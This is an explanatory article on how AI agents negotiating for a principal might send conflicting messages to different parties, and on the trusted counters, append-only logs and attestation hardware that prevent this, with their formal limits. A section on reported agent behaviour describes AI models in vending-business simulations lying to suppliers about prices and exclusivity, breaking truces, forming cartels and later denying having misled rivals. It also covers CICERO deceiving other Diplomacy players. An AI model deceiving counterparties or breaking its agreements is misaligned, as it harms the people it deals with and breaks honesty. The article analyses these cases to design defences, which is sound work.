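# Preventing AI agents from telling different parties different things: trusted counters, certified messages and their limits

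## What equivocation is, and what it is not

In distributed computing, equivocation means sending conflicting messages to different parties when the rules require the same message for all of them. It differs from the everyday sense of hedging or vagueness, because each conflicting message can be perfectly clear. Computer scientists encountered the problem while studying how machines can reach agreement when some of them misbehave. It now also concerns AI agents, meaning programs built on language models that negotiate, buy and sell for a person or an organisation (the agent's principal), because one agent can hold dozens of separate conversations about the same matter.

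Suppose a seller's AI agent has one exclusive licence to place, licence 41. It writes "it is yours" to buyer B and, in a separate conversation, to buyer C. Only one buyer can hold the licence, so the other will lose out and perhaps lose a deposit. Each message looks like a clear acceptance by itself. The two messages conflict, but only the agent has both.

Equivocation can arise wherever several parties depend on one speaker. *TrInc* (Douceur, Lorch and colleagues, 2009), a proposal for trusted hardware, gives the examples of a general who tells one ally to advance and another to retreat, and an election server that tells a voter it "counted your vote" and then reports a tally without it. Its most detailed example comes from BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose users trade pieces of a file. A user who has just received piece 5 acknowledges it to the supplier but tells everyone else that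 piece 5 is still missing. Other users then stay interested in trading for longer, and the user's download finishes sooner.

### Why signatures alone do not help

An obvious remedy is to make the agent sign what it writes. A digital signature is a string of characters that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this sender signed exactly this message. In practice the sender signs a hash of the message, which is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if even one letter of the message changes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash under a modern hash function, so nobody can reuse a signature from one message on another.

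If the agent signs both promises, B and C can each check the signature on their own message and find it genuine. Each buyer then knows who made the promise and that nobody altered it on the way, but learns nothing about the other's message. A signature covers only one text, and the agent can sign as many different texts as it likes.

Signatures do help the buyers if B and C compare notes. The two signed promises then prove the double-dealing to any court or referee, because a third party can check a digital signature as well as the original recipient can. This property is called transferable authentication. Codes based on a secret shared between sender and receiver take less computation, but they convince only the receiver. Even transferable proof is of limited help to a buyer who has already paid by the time the double-dealing is discovered.

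The buyers often cannot compare notes first, because they do not know of each other. Even when they do, comparing notes has a flaw, which *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) formalises in a proof. The paper considers a network of n participants, of whom at most f may be Byzantine. A Byzantine participant may deviate from the rules in any way, through a fault or by design, whereas one that merely crashes stays silent from then on. Messages always arrive eventually, but they can take any length of time. The sale of licence 41 is a small instance with n = 3, counting the agent and the two buyers, and f = 1, because only the agent misbehaves.

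Suppose B's server is down all afternoon and the agent honestly announces that C gets the licence. C must be able to act on the announcement without hearing from B, or any bidder with a broken server could block the sale for good. Likewise, if C's server is down and the agent honestly announces that B gets the licence, B must be able to act without hearing from C. Now suppose both servers work but messages between the buyers are slow, and the agent tells C that C won and tells B that B won. All the signatures are genuine, and each buyer sees exactly what it would see if the other's server were down, so both accept.

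So no rule for the buyers can both protect them from a dishonest agent and let one buyer finish when the agent is honest and the other buyer has crashed. Clement and colleagues proved this for every group with fewer than 3f + 1 participants, even for a modest task called reliable broadcast, in which all correct participants who accept a message from a given sender must accept the same one. The argument depends on there being no limit on message delays. If buyers knew that every message would arrive within an hour, they could agree to wait and exchange what they had received before paying. Some markets have such a limit, but an agent that negotiates by email with strangers does not.

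The other approach is to make the agent unable to equivocate by using a trusted component, a small piece of hardware or verified software that everyone assumes works correctly even if the agent using it does not. Douceur and colleagues asked what such a component must contain at minimum to rule out equivocation. They concluded that it needs a counter that only goes up and a key that signs each message together with a counter value.

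### The formal condition

Clement and colleagues define equivocation as sending different messages to different recipients in the same round when the protocol, the agreed rules of the exchange, requires sending them all the same message. They trace the word to earlier work by Chun and colleagues, who used it for "lying in different ways to different clients or servers". That description is slightly off, because lying is neither necessary nor sufficient for equivocation.

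To rule this out, they assume that a sender p can have a message m validated under a number k. They call k a key; "slot" is a better word here, since it avoids confusion with signing keys. Write valid_p(k, m) for the statement that p produced the pair (k, m) and that slot k validates m. Non-equivocation is then the guarantee that

valid_p(k, m) ∧ valid_p(k, m′) ⇒ m = m′

If two messages from the same sender both pass the check for the same slot, they are the same message. Each slot works for only one message, and the agent has no second slot with the same number. A signature also works for only one message, but the agent can always make another signature.

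In the sale, suppose the slot is "holder of licence 41" and the agent certifies "licence 41 goes to B". Any different text offered under that slot fails the check, so the agent cannot also give C a certified promise of the licence. C either receives the same message and learns that the licence goes to B, or receives nothing valid.

The formula compares texts, so the agent's two messages in the example would pass. Both read "it is yours", and they conflict only because "yours" refers to a different buyer in each. A message must therefore name the buyer to be suitable for certification.

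Someone must also decide which slot belongs to which matter. If slots are just running numbers, the agent can certify "licence 41 goes to B" under number 7 and "licence 41 goes to C" under number 8 without violating the formula. A buyer is safe only if a rule reserves one known slot for the award, or if the buyer can inspect every number the agent has used. Buyers must also refuse anything uncertified, because the agent can still send C an unsigned email about licence 41, and the guarantee does not cover it.

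Clement and colleagues informally describe the guarantee as one against "contradicting" messages, but their formula is stricter and requires the messages to be identical. Two texts that agree in substance but differ by a comma fail it. This difference matters for language models, though it hardly matters for machines that exchange votes and sequence numbers.

The condition doesn't depend on intent either. An agent has still equivocated if it promised the licence to B, lost that conversation from its working memory, and then promised the licence to C in good faith. Byzantine faults include accidental failures, and C is in the same position as if the agent had lied.

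### Hard cases

Most complaints about what an agent told whom are complaints about something other than equivocation. Variations on the licence show where the border runs.

Suppose the agent falsely tells both buyers that licence 41 covers Canada. This is a lie, and possibly fraud, but it is not equivocation because both buyers received the same message. A trusted component would certify this false message just as it would a true one. At most, it would prevent the agent from later showing a regulator a different message for the same slot.

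A broken promise is not equivocation either, but for a different reason. The conflict is between a message and an act. If the agent announces to all bidders that B gets the licence and the seller then transfers it to C, B has excellent evidence for a contract claim, but the certificate does nothing to make the seller perform. To catch this, somebody has to watch what the agent does as well as what it writes.

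An agent that changes its decision is not equivocating as long as the rules allow revisions and give each one its own slot, such as "licence 41, version 1" and "licence 41, version 2". For example, an agent might certify on Monday that licence 41 goes to B, then certify on Tuesday that it goes to C because B's payment failed. The two texts conflict, but they belong to different rounds, and anyone who receives both can see which came later. If the rules make the award final, there is no version 2 to certify. An agent could abuse revisions by sending version 2 only to C while B goes on relying on version 1. The formula still holds in that case, because each version has a single text, but B never received a message it should have had.

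Silence towards one party is not equivocation. If the agent awards the licence to B and never answers C, there is no pair of messages to compare. If the rules oblige the agent to answer C, its silence is an omission, a different fault that needs a different remedy, such as a deadline after which C may treat the bid as lost. The distinction is less clear when a message has a place for every item. A BitTorrent user, for example, reports its holdings as a row of ones and zeros, one digit for each piece. Leaving out piece 5 puts a zero in the fifth place, which amounts to saying "I do not have piece 5" and conflicts with the acknowledgement the user gave the supplier.

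An agent can keep information confidential without equivocating. Suppose C asks how much B has bid, and the agent declines to answer but later reports B's figure to its principal. C and the principal have properly received different things, because no rule entitles C to what the principal receives. To commit itself to one figure while keeping it secret, the agent can send every bidder the same hash of B's bid, computed with some random padding so that nobody can find the figure by trying out likely prices, and disclose the bid and padding after the sale.

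Whether customer-specific prices count as equivocation also depends on the rules. Suppose the agent quotes B $900 and C $1,100 for comparable licences. If each customer negotiates individually, B's price and C's price are answers to separate questions, each with its own slot. The quotes may be unfair, or unlawful in some places, but they are not equivocation. If the agent adds to each quote "this is our list price, the same for everyone", it is equivocating, because it has given two answers to one question and broken a rule that it stated itself.

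The last case hardly arises with ordinary software. A language model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same question asked twice tends to produce two wordings. Suppose B asks about sublicensing and reads "Yes, within the EU", while C asks the same thing and reads "You may, provided the sublicensee is based in the EU". The answers don't conflict, so this is not equivocation, but a component that tests for m = m′ would refuse to certify the second one. Random draws can also yield "yes" for B and "no" for C. If the terms are meant to be the same for every bidder, that is equivocation, even though nobody planned to deceive. An equality check would reject both pairs. Separating the harmless pair from the harmful one takes a conflict rule, a stated test of when two messages contradict each other, and such a rule is hard to write for free-form text.

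In all these cases, whether an agent equivocated depends on whether the rules required it to send everyone the same message. People who deploy agents tend not to write those rules down. Unless someone has specified which statements the agent must make identically to everyone, there is little basis for accusing it of equivocation, and a trusted component has nothing to enforce.

### Reported behaviour of AI agents

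Much of the recent public evidence on how AI agents treat their counterparties comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run small businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It looks for suppliers online and bargains with them by email. Its instructions make the final bank balance the sole measure of success. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They may cooperate and trade, but Andon scores each one separately.

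False competitor quotes are the best-documented misconduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It had asked to pay $1.00, and the supplier had refused. It then wrote to a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, the same model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

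Each of these lies went to a single listener. They are not equivocation, because no rule of the simulation requires a buyer to describe its other suppliers to everyone in the same words. Different rules could make them equivocation. Suppose buyers had to certify "the price I now pay for soda" to any supplier who asked, using the same text for everyone that day. The old supplier knows the true price and would reject any other. Once the agent had certified $1.35 to the old supplier, a claim of $1.00 would fail the new supplier's check. A trusted component can therefore block a lie if another party already holds the true version under the same slot. It would not stop an agent that certified $1.00 first and never wrote to the old supplier that day.

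Grok 4.7, from xAI, came closer to equivocation. It asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 for a price of $2.45, and almost immediately told a second supplier that its "other wholesaler" was at $2.45. The two companies were left with different information about the same price. Only the second message contained a false statement, and here too the rules did not require Grok to tell both companies the same thing.

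Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, the text it has before it as it writes, or if its written reasoning shows deliberate invention. Applying that test requires access to the model's context or reasoning. Establishing equivocation requires only the two messages and the rule, so two buyers could do it without access to the model. In the same post, Andon also warns against assuming that all AI agents behave this way. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, never lied in the benchmark, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model it had seen lie to suppliers.

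The case closest to licence 41 involves an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Inc. quotes Andon as listing "lying to suppliers about exclusivity" among the model's concerning actions. Telling one supplier "I buy only from you" would be an ordinary falsehood, but telling two suppliers would be the licence example from the buyer's side, because both would be promised the same exclusive position. Even then, somebody would have to show that both suppliers had a claim to the same answer, which an exclusive supply contract would help establish.

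The broken truces are a different problem from equivocation. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rival agents, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the same counts, names the other models as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and reports that Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Sol may well have sent every rival the same proposal in the same words. It broke a promise by undercutting the price it had proposed, which certified messages would not have prevented.

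The counts deserve some caution. Both articles relay other outlets' accounts of Andon's findings, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both also attribute Opus 5's balance of $11,182 to the competition, but Andon Labs lists it on the leaderboard for models playing alone. The counts of 11, two and one are also totals, not rates. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, and a model that makes more agreements has more of them to break.

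The members of a cartel need to tell one another the same price, so a device that guaranteed consistent messages would help them, if it had any effect.

Opus 4.6 also contradicted itself over time. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that the model deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it several simulated months later. If the advice and the denial went to the same rival, no second party was involved, and the denial was a lie about the past. Ordinary signatures would have been enough here, because a rival holding the signed recommendation could have shown it.

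CICERO, the system Meta presented in 2022 for the board game Diplomacy, sent contradictory private messages to other players. In Diplomacy, seven players, each running a European power, negotiate in private and then submit their moves simultaneously. In one game that Peter Park and colleagues described in a 2023 survey of AI deception, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that the attack could go ahead.

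Germany and England received incompatible statements from one sender about the same plan, which looks like the licence example. But Diplomacy has no rule that players must describe their plans to everyone alike. Private double-dealing is part of the game, and experienced players expect it. The rules do require a single version of each player's moves. Each player gives one set of orders to one adjudicator, who resolves them on a board that everybody sees. CICERO could therefore tell England and Germany different things about the North Sea, but it could not send its fleet there in one version of the game and keep it at home in another.

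## How a trusted log or counter prevents two versions of one message

Moves in the game Diplomacy stay consistent because every player sends orders to the same adjudicator. A seller's agent that deals with strangers by email shares no adjudicator with them, but a trusted component inside the sender's machine can do part of the adjudicator's job. It keeps the only official record of what the sender has certified and signs nothing that contradicts that record.

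### A log that can only grow

Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, proposed keeping the record as a log. Their design, A2M, gives a computer one or more lists of numbered entries and a signing key that the computer's other software cannot read. That software can request five operations:

- *append* puts a value in the next free position;
- *lookup* returns a signed reply about one position;
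- *end* returns a signed reply about the last entry;
- *truncate* discards old entries to free memory;
- *advance* jumps to a higher position and leaves the ones in between empty for good.

No operation replaces an entry. The software normally appends a hash of a message and keeps the message itself outside the log.

A signed lookup reply contains the log's identifier, the position in question and a nonce, which is a random number that the person asking picks. It also gives the position's status: assigned, unassigned, skipped or forgotten. For an assigned position, the reply includes the stored value and a running digest of the log. A2M computes the digest at position H from the new value x and the previous digest:

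d_H = h(H ‖ x ‖ d_{H−1}), with d_0 = 0

Here h is a hash function and ‖ joins its inputs. Each digest depends on the one before, so changing an early entry would change every later digest. Two people who hold the same digest for position 20 know that it was computed from the same history, unless the sender has used *advance*, which can break the chain.

Suppose position 7 holds the hash of "licence 41 goes to B". If C asks about position 7, the agent can pass on a signed reply containing that hash, or it can stay silent. It could send the text "licence 41 goes to C" along with the reply, but C would hash the text and find that it doesn't match. The agent can't reuse the position by truncating the log either, because the device would then report position 7 as forgotten, and C would know that the log has moved past it.

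This protection depends on buyers knowing beforehand which device and log the agent will use. Otherwise, the agent could keep one log for B and another for C, and each log would be consistent by itself. Chun and colleagues therefore require the sender to announce during setup its device's key and the log it will use for each purpose. Anyone checking the sender's messages treats these as part of its identity.

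Where to put the log also depends on who might cheat. Chun and colleagues distinguish a machine whose honest owner has lost control of its software from one whose owner is the cheat. They describe five places to put the log, from an isolated program on the same computer to dedicated hardware. All five work against hacked software, but only tamper-resistant hardware and a separate service run by a trusted outsider work against a dishonest owner. A seller who profits from selling licence 41 twice is a dishonest owner, so an isolated program on the seller's own server would not reassure the buyers.

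### Reducing the log to a counter and a key

A tamper-resistant chip has little memory, and a log can fill it. Douceur and colleagues realised that the device only has to store its current count, not the messages. Their design, TrInc, puts a key and a monotonic counter (one that can go up but never down) into a small device that can connect through an ordinary USB port.

To certify a message, the sender gives the device three things: the identity i of a counter, the new value c′ it wants, and the hash h of the message. The device looks up the counter's current value c and checks that c ≤ c′. If so, it signs an attestation with five fields,

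⟨I, i, c, c′, h⟩

where I is the device's own identity, and then sets the counter to c′. Including the old value as well as the new one shows the receiver exactly which numbers this message has used up. An attestation with values 6 and 9 covers 7, 8 and 9. Because the counter never goes down, no later attestation can cover any of those numbers again.

According to Douceur and colleagues, two attestations can overlap only if the counter goes down, somebody breaks the cryptography, two counters in one device share an identity, or two devices share an identity. To keep its counters' identities unique, the device numbers them from another counter that also only goes up. A sender can delete a counter and create a new one, but the new one gets a number that the device has never used.

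They also argue that nothing much smaller could work. If a device must certify n messages but has fewer than log₂(n) bits of memory, it has fewer than n possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one. It then has no record of what it signed in between, and the sender can obtain a conflicting attestation. For a million messages, the minimum is about 20 bits.

Douceur and colleagues rebuilt A2M from TrInc to show that a counter can replace a log. The host computer keeps the entries on its own untrusted disk and uses two counters for each log, one for the highest position and one for the lowest position still kept. To append a value, the host raises the high counter by one, binds the value's hash to the new number and stores the attestation next to the entry. It answers a lookup by sending the stored attestation, without using the trusted device. If someone asks about a position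 beyond the end of the log, the device signs the current high value together with the asker's nonce. If the host has discarded the entry, the device signs the current low value with the nonce instead.

A dishonest host can still erase the entry at position 7 from its disk, but then it has no acceptable answer when asked about it. The high counter shows that the log has passed 7, and the low counter doesn't show 7 as discarded. The host could raise the low counter, but that would reveal that it had discarded the entry.

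Because attestations are stored outside the device, an honest agent can lose one. If the power fails after the counter reaches 7 but before the host saves the attestation, the agent can't show anyone what slot 7 contains, and others can't distinguish it from an agent that is hiding the contents. TrInc therefore keeps its most recent attestations in a short queue inside the device, where the host can fetch them after a restart.

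### Licence 41, step by step

Suppose the agent uses one TrInc counter for everything it certifies, and the counter stands at 6. The agent makes four requests.

| Message the agent wants to certify | Slot requested | Counter before | What the device returns | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Licence 41 goes to B" | 7 | 6 | Attestation with values 6 and 7 | 7 |
| "Licence 41 goes to C" | 7 | 7 | Attestation with values 7 and 7 | 7 |
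| "Licence 41 goes to C" | 6 | 7 | Nothing, because 6 is below 7 | 7 |
| "Licence 41 goes to C" | 8 | 7 | Attestation with values 7 and 8 | 8 |

The second request is the attempted equivocation, but the device still returns a genuine signature over C's text, because TrInc lets a sender repeat the current value to report where its counter stands. An attestation whose old and new values are equal covers no numbers and binds no message, so C's software must reject it. If the software checks only the signature and the number 7, the equivocation succeeds. This mistake is less likely with A2M, because none of its operations writes to a position that the log has already filled or passed. If the agent appends the text for C, that text gets position 8.

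The fourth request succeeds, as the counter's rules require, because slot 8 was free. B and C now both hold valid certificates for licence 41.

C can tell from the old value that the agent used slot 7, but nothing in C's certificate shows whether the slot holds a price list, the award of licence 12 or a promise to B. C has therefore bought a licence that belongs to somebody else, even though the counter worked as its designers claim.

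### Demanding the history or naming the slot

One remedy is for C to refuse slot 8 until the agent has produced slots 1 to 7. *CheapBFT* (Kapitza, Behl and colleagues, 2012) applies this rule automatically. It keeps copies of a service on several machines. Each machine has a trusted counter called CASH, which also remembers the last number it has seen from each of the other machines and accepts a message only if its number comes next. When the machines suspect a fault and change leader, the new leader must hand over a message for every counter value since the last checkpoint, so a gap in the numbers shows that it is holding a message back.

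If the first award counts, the rule protects both buyers in the sale without either having to contact the other. B checks slots 1 to 6, finds no earlier award of licence 41 and can safely pay. C checks slots 1 to 7, finds the award to B and does not pay.

The machines in CheapBFT can share everything because they all run the same service, but the agent's customers are competitors. In buying one licence, C would get to read every certified offer, price and refusal that the agent had sent to anyone. Sending C only the hashes of the earlier messages would prove that none is missing, but C could not tell whether one of them awards licence 41. If the agent said that slot 7 was irrelevant, C would have to trust it, which is what C wanted to avoid. A counter used only for awards would reduce the leak to a list of who bought what, which some sellers could accept.

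The other remedy is to reserve a log position for the subject before the sale begins. Chun and colleagues mention tying log positions to steps of a protocol, so that a sender can commit to only one item per step. Even people who cannot reach each other then know that they will see the same item. A seller could keep a log for awards in which position 41 stands for licence 41, and C would look only at that position.

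Using log position 41 for the award of licence 41 works well only if the licences are sold in numerical order. If licence 41 is sold first, the log moves to position 41 and permanently closes positions 1 to 40. A separate counter for each licence avoids this problem. An award of licence 41 is then valid only if it moves that licence's counter from 0 to 1, which can happen only once.

The buyers still need to know which counter belongs to licence 41. A TrInc device numbers its counters in order of creation, so the numbers don't identify the licences. If the agent tells B that licence 41 is counter 12 and tells C that it is counter 13, each buyer will see a valid first step, and neither could tell from the certificates that the other was given a different counter. Both buyers must therefore get the list matching licences to counters from the same place, such as a public sale notice. Alternatively,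 the agent could certify the whole list once, in a slot that everyone knows in advance, such as the first value of the device's first counter.

CASH comes closer to named slots. Its full version gives each counter a name, which could be "licence 41", and the device includes that name in what it authenticates. The operator has to set up all the names when the system starts, which suits a fixed catalogue of licences but not an agent whose customers raise new questions every day.

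Named slots keep other customers' business private. The agent can show C that somebody has used the slot for licence 41 without naming B, as long as it adds random padding to the certified text, as it would for a secret bid. Named slots are the better remedy for an exclusive licence, while demanding the history makes more sense where the participants are supposed to see everything or where nobody can list the subjects in advance.

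What goes into the message matters as much as which slot it uses. Douceur and colleagues found this when they applied TrInc to BitTorrent, where users hide some of the file pieces they have. Suppose a user certifies only how many pieces it holds and which ones. It receives piece a from Alice and certifies "one piece: a". It then receives b from Bob and c from Charlie, and sends both of them the same certificate, "two pieces: b and c". No slot has two texts, and Bob and Charlie each see their own piece on the list, but the new certificate omits piece a.

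The fix was to make each certificate also name the piece that just arrived. Every piece then needs its own step of the counter, so the count can't fall behind the number of pieces acknowledged. In a test with 23 downloaders and one source, the others stopped serving a user once they caught it hiding pieces. In a representative run, that user took 27% longer than average to finish.

### Proving that a reply is current

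Signatures don't expire, so if the agent obtained a signed reply in the morning that the slot for licence 41 was unassigned, it can still show that reply to C after awarding the licence to B at noon. Chun and colleagues describe a file server that uses the same trick, hiding one client's latest change from another by leaving it off the end of the log.

The nonce prevents this. C picks a fresh random number and sends it to the agent, which must get the device to sign it together with the current state. A reply signed before C picked the number cannot contain it. In A2M, the nonce goes into the *lookup* or *end* request. In TrInc, the sender submits the nonce in place of a message hash and leaves the counter unchanged, so the device has to allow a new counter value equal to the old one.

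A fresh reply shows the state at some moment after C asked, but it doesn't reserve anything. If C learns at 2:00 that the slot is free, the agent can still certify the award to B at 2:01. So C should pay only after receiving the award certificate itself. If the slot can be used only once, C doesn't need to check that the certificate is fresh, because nothing can replace it.

Where the rules allow revisions, it matters more whether a message is the latest version. Suppose B holds version 1 of the award and the agent has sent version 2 to C without telling B. B can ask for the current value of the licence's counter. If it is 2, B knows that a later version exists and can demand to see it. The agent can refuse to answer, but B then has a reason to withhold payment.

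### Size and speed

Early trusted hardware was slow. Douceur and colleagues ran TrInc on commercial smartcards, which took about an eighth of a second or more to certify a message. On the same kind of card, appending an entry took 552 milliseconds with a full A2M log and 188 milliseconds with the version rebuilt from TrInc. Many computers already contained a trusted platform module, a security chip on the main board, but Kapitza and colleagues reported in 2012 that the available modules allowed only one counter increment every 3.5 seconds, to keep the counter from wearing out.

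Later designs moved the counter onto a reprogrammable chip. CASH sits on an expansion card. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) builds the counter into a network card, so messages pass through it on their way out.

| Design | Hardware | Time to certify one message | Trusted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrInc (2009) | Smartcard | 129 ms with a shared key, 230 ms with a public-key signature | No line count reported |
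| CASH, in CheapBFT (2012) | Reprogrammable chip on an expansion card | 57 µs, or over 17,500 messages a second | About 21,500 lines |
| TNIC (2025) | Reprogrammable network card | 23 µs | 2,114 lines |

Comparing total line counts overstates how much the trusted core shrank. Of CASH's 21,500 lines, 18,500 handle communication with the rest of the computer, and only about 3,000 implement the counter and the cryptography. TNIC's total covers only the part that certifies and checks messages, so the fair comparison is with CASH's 3,000 lines. By that measure, the trusted core shrank by perhaps a third.

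Giantsidi and colleagues measured TNIC's 23 microseconds on real cards, and moving data to and from the card takes 16 of those microseconds. Their results for complete applications, which show up to six times the throughput of designs that use protected processors, are partly emulated. They did not have cards for all three of their servers, so they added delays in software to match the ones they had measured.

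Machines that copy a database between them need this speed because they certify every message they exchange. For an agent that awards a few licences a day, a smartcard from 2009 would be fast enough.

The fast designs, CASH and TNIC, also rely on a secret key that the participating devices share, so checking a certificate takes a device that holds the key. This suits a data centre better than a market, where a buyer who is a stranger to the seller is unlikely to have one. TrInc's slower public-key mode lets anyone check a certificate with ordinary software, so it suits licence 41 better.

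TNIC keeps a separate counter for each connection, so message 7 to B and message 7 to C can have different texts. To prevent equivocation, the sender has to certify a message once and send that same certified message to everyone. C is protected only if it insists on receiving this common message and refuses one made for its own connection.

### What "small enough to verify" has meant

Designers usually justify trusting these components by their small size, but they make the argument in different ways. Chun and colleagues described A2M as easy to verify formally, and their prototype was ordinary software. Douceur and colleagues gave a short written argument that attestations cannot overlap. Kapitza and colleagues counted lines of code, reasoning that a smaller program has fewer errors for an attacker to exploit.

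Giantsidi and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that proves statements about every possible run of a protocol, to prove that a device which completes the setup procedure is in the expected state. They also proved that every message a receiver accepts came from an authentic device, and that a receiver accepts messages in the order they were sent, without gaps or repeats.

These Tamarin proofs cover a model of the protocol, not the 2,114 lines of hardware code, so a programming error in that code could break a guarantee that holds in the model. The statements about order describe what a single receiver accepts. They rule out equivocation between B and C only if both receive the same certified message, which depends on how people use the card. None of the proofs concerns what a message means, so they do not rule out the double award under slots 7 and 8.

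### Protecting the whole agent instead

Another approach is to put the entire agent inside protected hardware and prove to outsiders which program is running. The proof, called remote attestation, is a statement about the program that the hardware signs. This prevents equivocation when the program itself rules out conflicting messages. In *RECIPE*, Giantsidi, Giortamis and colleagues (2025) run standard data-copying protocols inside protected processors. They argue that a machine that has passed attestation will follow its protocol faithfully, and the protocol never sends conflicting messages.

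A program that runs a language model can produce many different outputs. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs AI agents inside a virtual machine whose memory the cloud operator cannot read or alter. Omega also protects the graphics processor that runs the model. When an agent finishes a task, Omega returns the result with a signed report that covers the agent's code, the model, the policies in force, the user's input, the result and a nonce.

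Suppose the seller's agent runs in Omega. B receives "licence 41 goes to B" and a report showing that this model, with this code and B's input, produced that answer. C receives "licence 41 goes to C" and the same kind of report for C's input. Both reports are true, because the two conversations were separate inputs to the same program and it gave a different answer to each. Neither buyer can learn from its own report that the other report exists.

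Omega does contain a trusted counter, but uses it to number the entries in the agent's stored memory so that nobody can swap in an older copy. Omega also keeps a tamper-evident log of what its agents do. An auditor with access to the complete log could find both awards, perhaps after both buyers had paid.

Protecting the whole agent also requires trusting far more hardware and software. Omega depends on AMD's processor protection, Nvidia's graphics hardware and the software that manages agents, and it does not defend against physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from timing and similar traces. Giantsidi and colleagues estimated that running a simple data-copying program inside a protected virtual machine means trusting about 2.3 million lines of code, most of them in the operating system. In return, the buyer learns things a counter can't show, such as which model wrote the offer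 and whether anyone tampered with it.

The two approaches could be combined. Omega checks each of an agent's calls to tools and other agents against a policy that the agent cannot bypass. An operator could write a policy that lets awards leave the system only through a tool that certifies them in named slots. The attestation report would show C that this policy was in force, and the slot would show that licence 41 had no other certified holder. The policy would not cover a promise the seller's staff made by telephone.

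## What non-equivocation is proved to achieve

A named slot protects any buyer who insists on seeing the certificate for licence 41. It doesn't ensure that every buyer gets to see the certificate, and it doesn't help several machines reach a joint decision when some of them misbehave. Researchers in distributed computing have studied how much a trusted component helps with these harder tasks. They usually measure this by how many participants a group needs to withstand f faulty ones.

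### Reliable broadcast and the size of the group

The simplest of these tasks is reliable broadcast. One participant, the sender, has a message for the whole group, and a participant "delivers" a message when it accepts it as final. Clement and colleagues set five conditions:

- a correct sender delivers its own message;
- if one correct participant delivers a message, all correct participants eventually do;
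- if the sender is correct, no correct participant delivers anything the sender did not send;
- no two correct participants deliver different messages;
- no correct participant delivers more than one message.

A slot alone does not meet the requirement that everyone eventually delivers the message. Once B has accepted the award of licence 41, C must learn of it too, even if the agent never writes to C. If a faulty sender sends nothing to anyone, no one has to deliver a message.

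When participants can only crash, each one can forward the first message it receives and then deliver it. This works with as few as f + 1 participants. A Byzantine sender can defeat it by sending two different messages to different participants.

In the classic remedy, which Bracha published in 1984, each participant echoes the sender's message to everyone and waits for ⌈(n + f + 1)/2⌉ matching echoes. With four participants, at most one of them dishonest (n = 4, f = 1), that means three echoes. Any two sets of three participants out of four share at least two members. At least one of those two is honest and echoes only one message, so two different messages can't both collect three echoes. If the sender is honest, three echoes always arrive, because at most one participant withholds its echo. A further round of messages ensures that if one honest participant delivers the message, the other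 honest participants do too.

With three participants, the formula still requires three echoes, so one silent participant can block the broadcast. If two echoes were enough, a liar could echo one message to one honest participant and a different message to the other, and each could accept a different message. No cleverer scheme avoids this, because reliable broadcast with Byzantine faults requires n ≥ 3f + 1 in an asynchronous network, where messages can take any length of time.

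Groups often need consensus or replication, which require more than broadcast. In consensus, participants agree on one decision. In replication, several machines run copies of one service and process the same requests in the same order. Both need 2f + 1 participants to tolerate f faults, even if machines only crash, because in a group of 2f each half could mistake the other's silence for a crash and decide alone.

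The systems built on A2M and TrInc used 2f + 1 machines to replicate a service while tolerating f Byzantine faults. An operator who wants to survive ten faulty machines needs 21 instead of 31. The systems' designers attributed this reduction to non-equivocation, but Clement and colleagues showed that the signatures on the attestations were just as necessary.

| Faults | Tools | Participants needed for consensus | With f = 1 |
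|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | None | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Byzantine | None | 3f + 1 | 4 |
| Byzantine | Transferable signatures only | 3f + 1 | 4 |
| Byzantine | Non-equivocation only | 3f + 1 | 4 |
| Byzantine | Both | 2f + 1 | 3 |

These numbers are necessary, but they alone don't guarantee a decision. If messages can be delayed without limit, even the possibility of one crash can keep a group undecided forever, so practical protocols also make random choices or assume that the network will eventually deliver messages on time.

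### Why non-equivocation needs signatures

Signatures alone aren't enough because two buyers who can't reach each other may hold genuine but different promises. Non-equivocation alone isn't enough either, because one participant can't check what another reports about the agent. Clement and colleagues prove this by constructing several runs of a supposed protocol and using the fact that a participant who sees exactly the same messages in two runs must act the same way in both.

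Take n = 3 and f = 1, with the agent A as sender and B and C as buyers. Nobody can equivocate. Each participant can identify the sender of any message it receives directly, but can't prove this to anyone else. Let m be "licence 41 goes to C" and m′ be "licence 41 goes to B", and suppose some protocol achieves reliable broadcast under these conditions.

- Run 1: C crashes at the start. A broadcasts m′, and messages between A and B travel quickly. A and B must deliver m′ without hearing from C.
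- Run 2: C works, but its messages to and from B are slow. A broadcasts m′ and crashes once B has delivered it, and nothing from A ever reaches C. Until then, B sees what it saw in run 1, so it delivers m′. C must eventually deliver m′ too, and has only B's word to go on.
- Run 3: Everyone is correct and A broadcasts m′, but A's messages to C take longer to arrive than C needed to decide in run 2. C sees the same as in run 2, so it delivers m′.
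- Run 4: A is correct and broadcasts m. B is faulty and behaves towards C as if A had broadcast m′. A's messages to C are again slow. C sees the same as in run 3 and delivers m′, while A delivers m.

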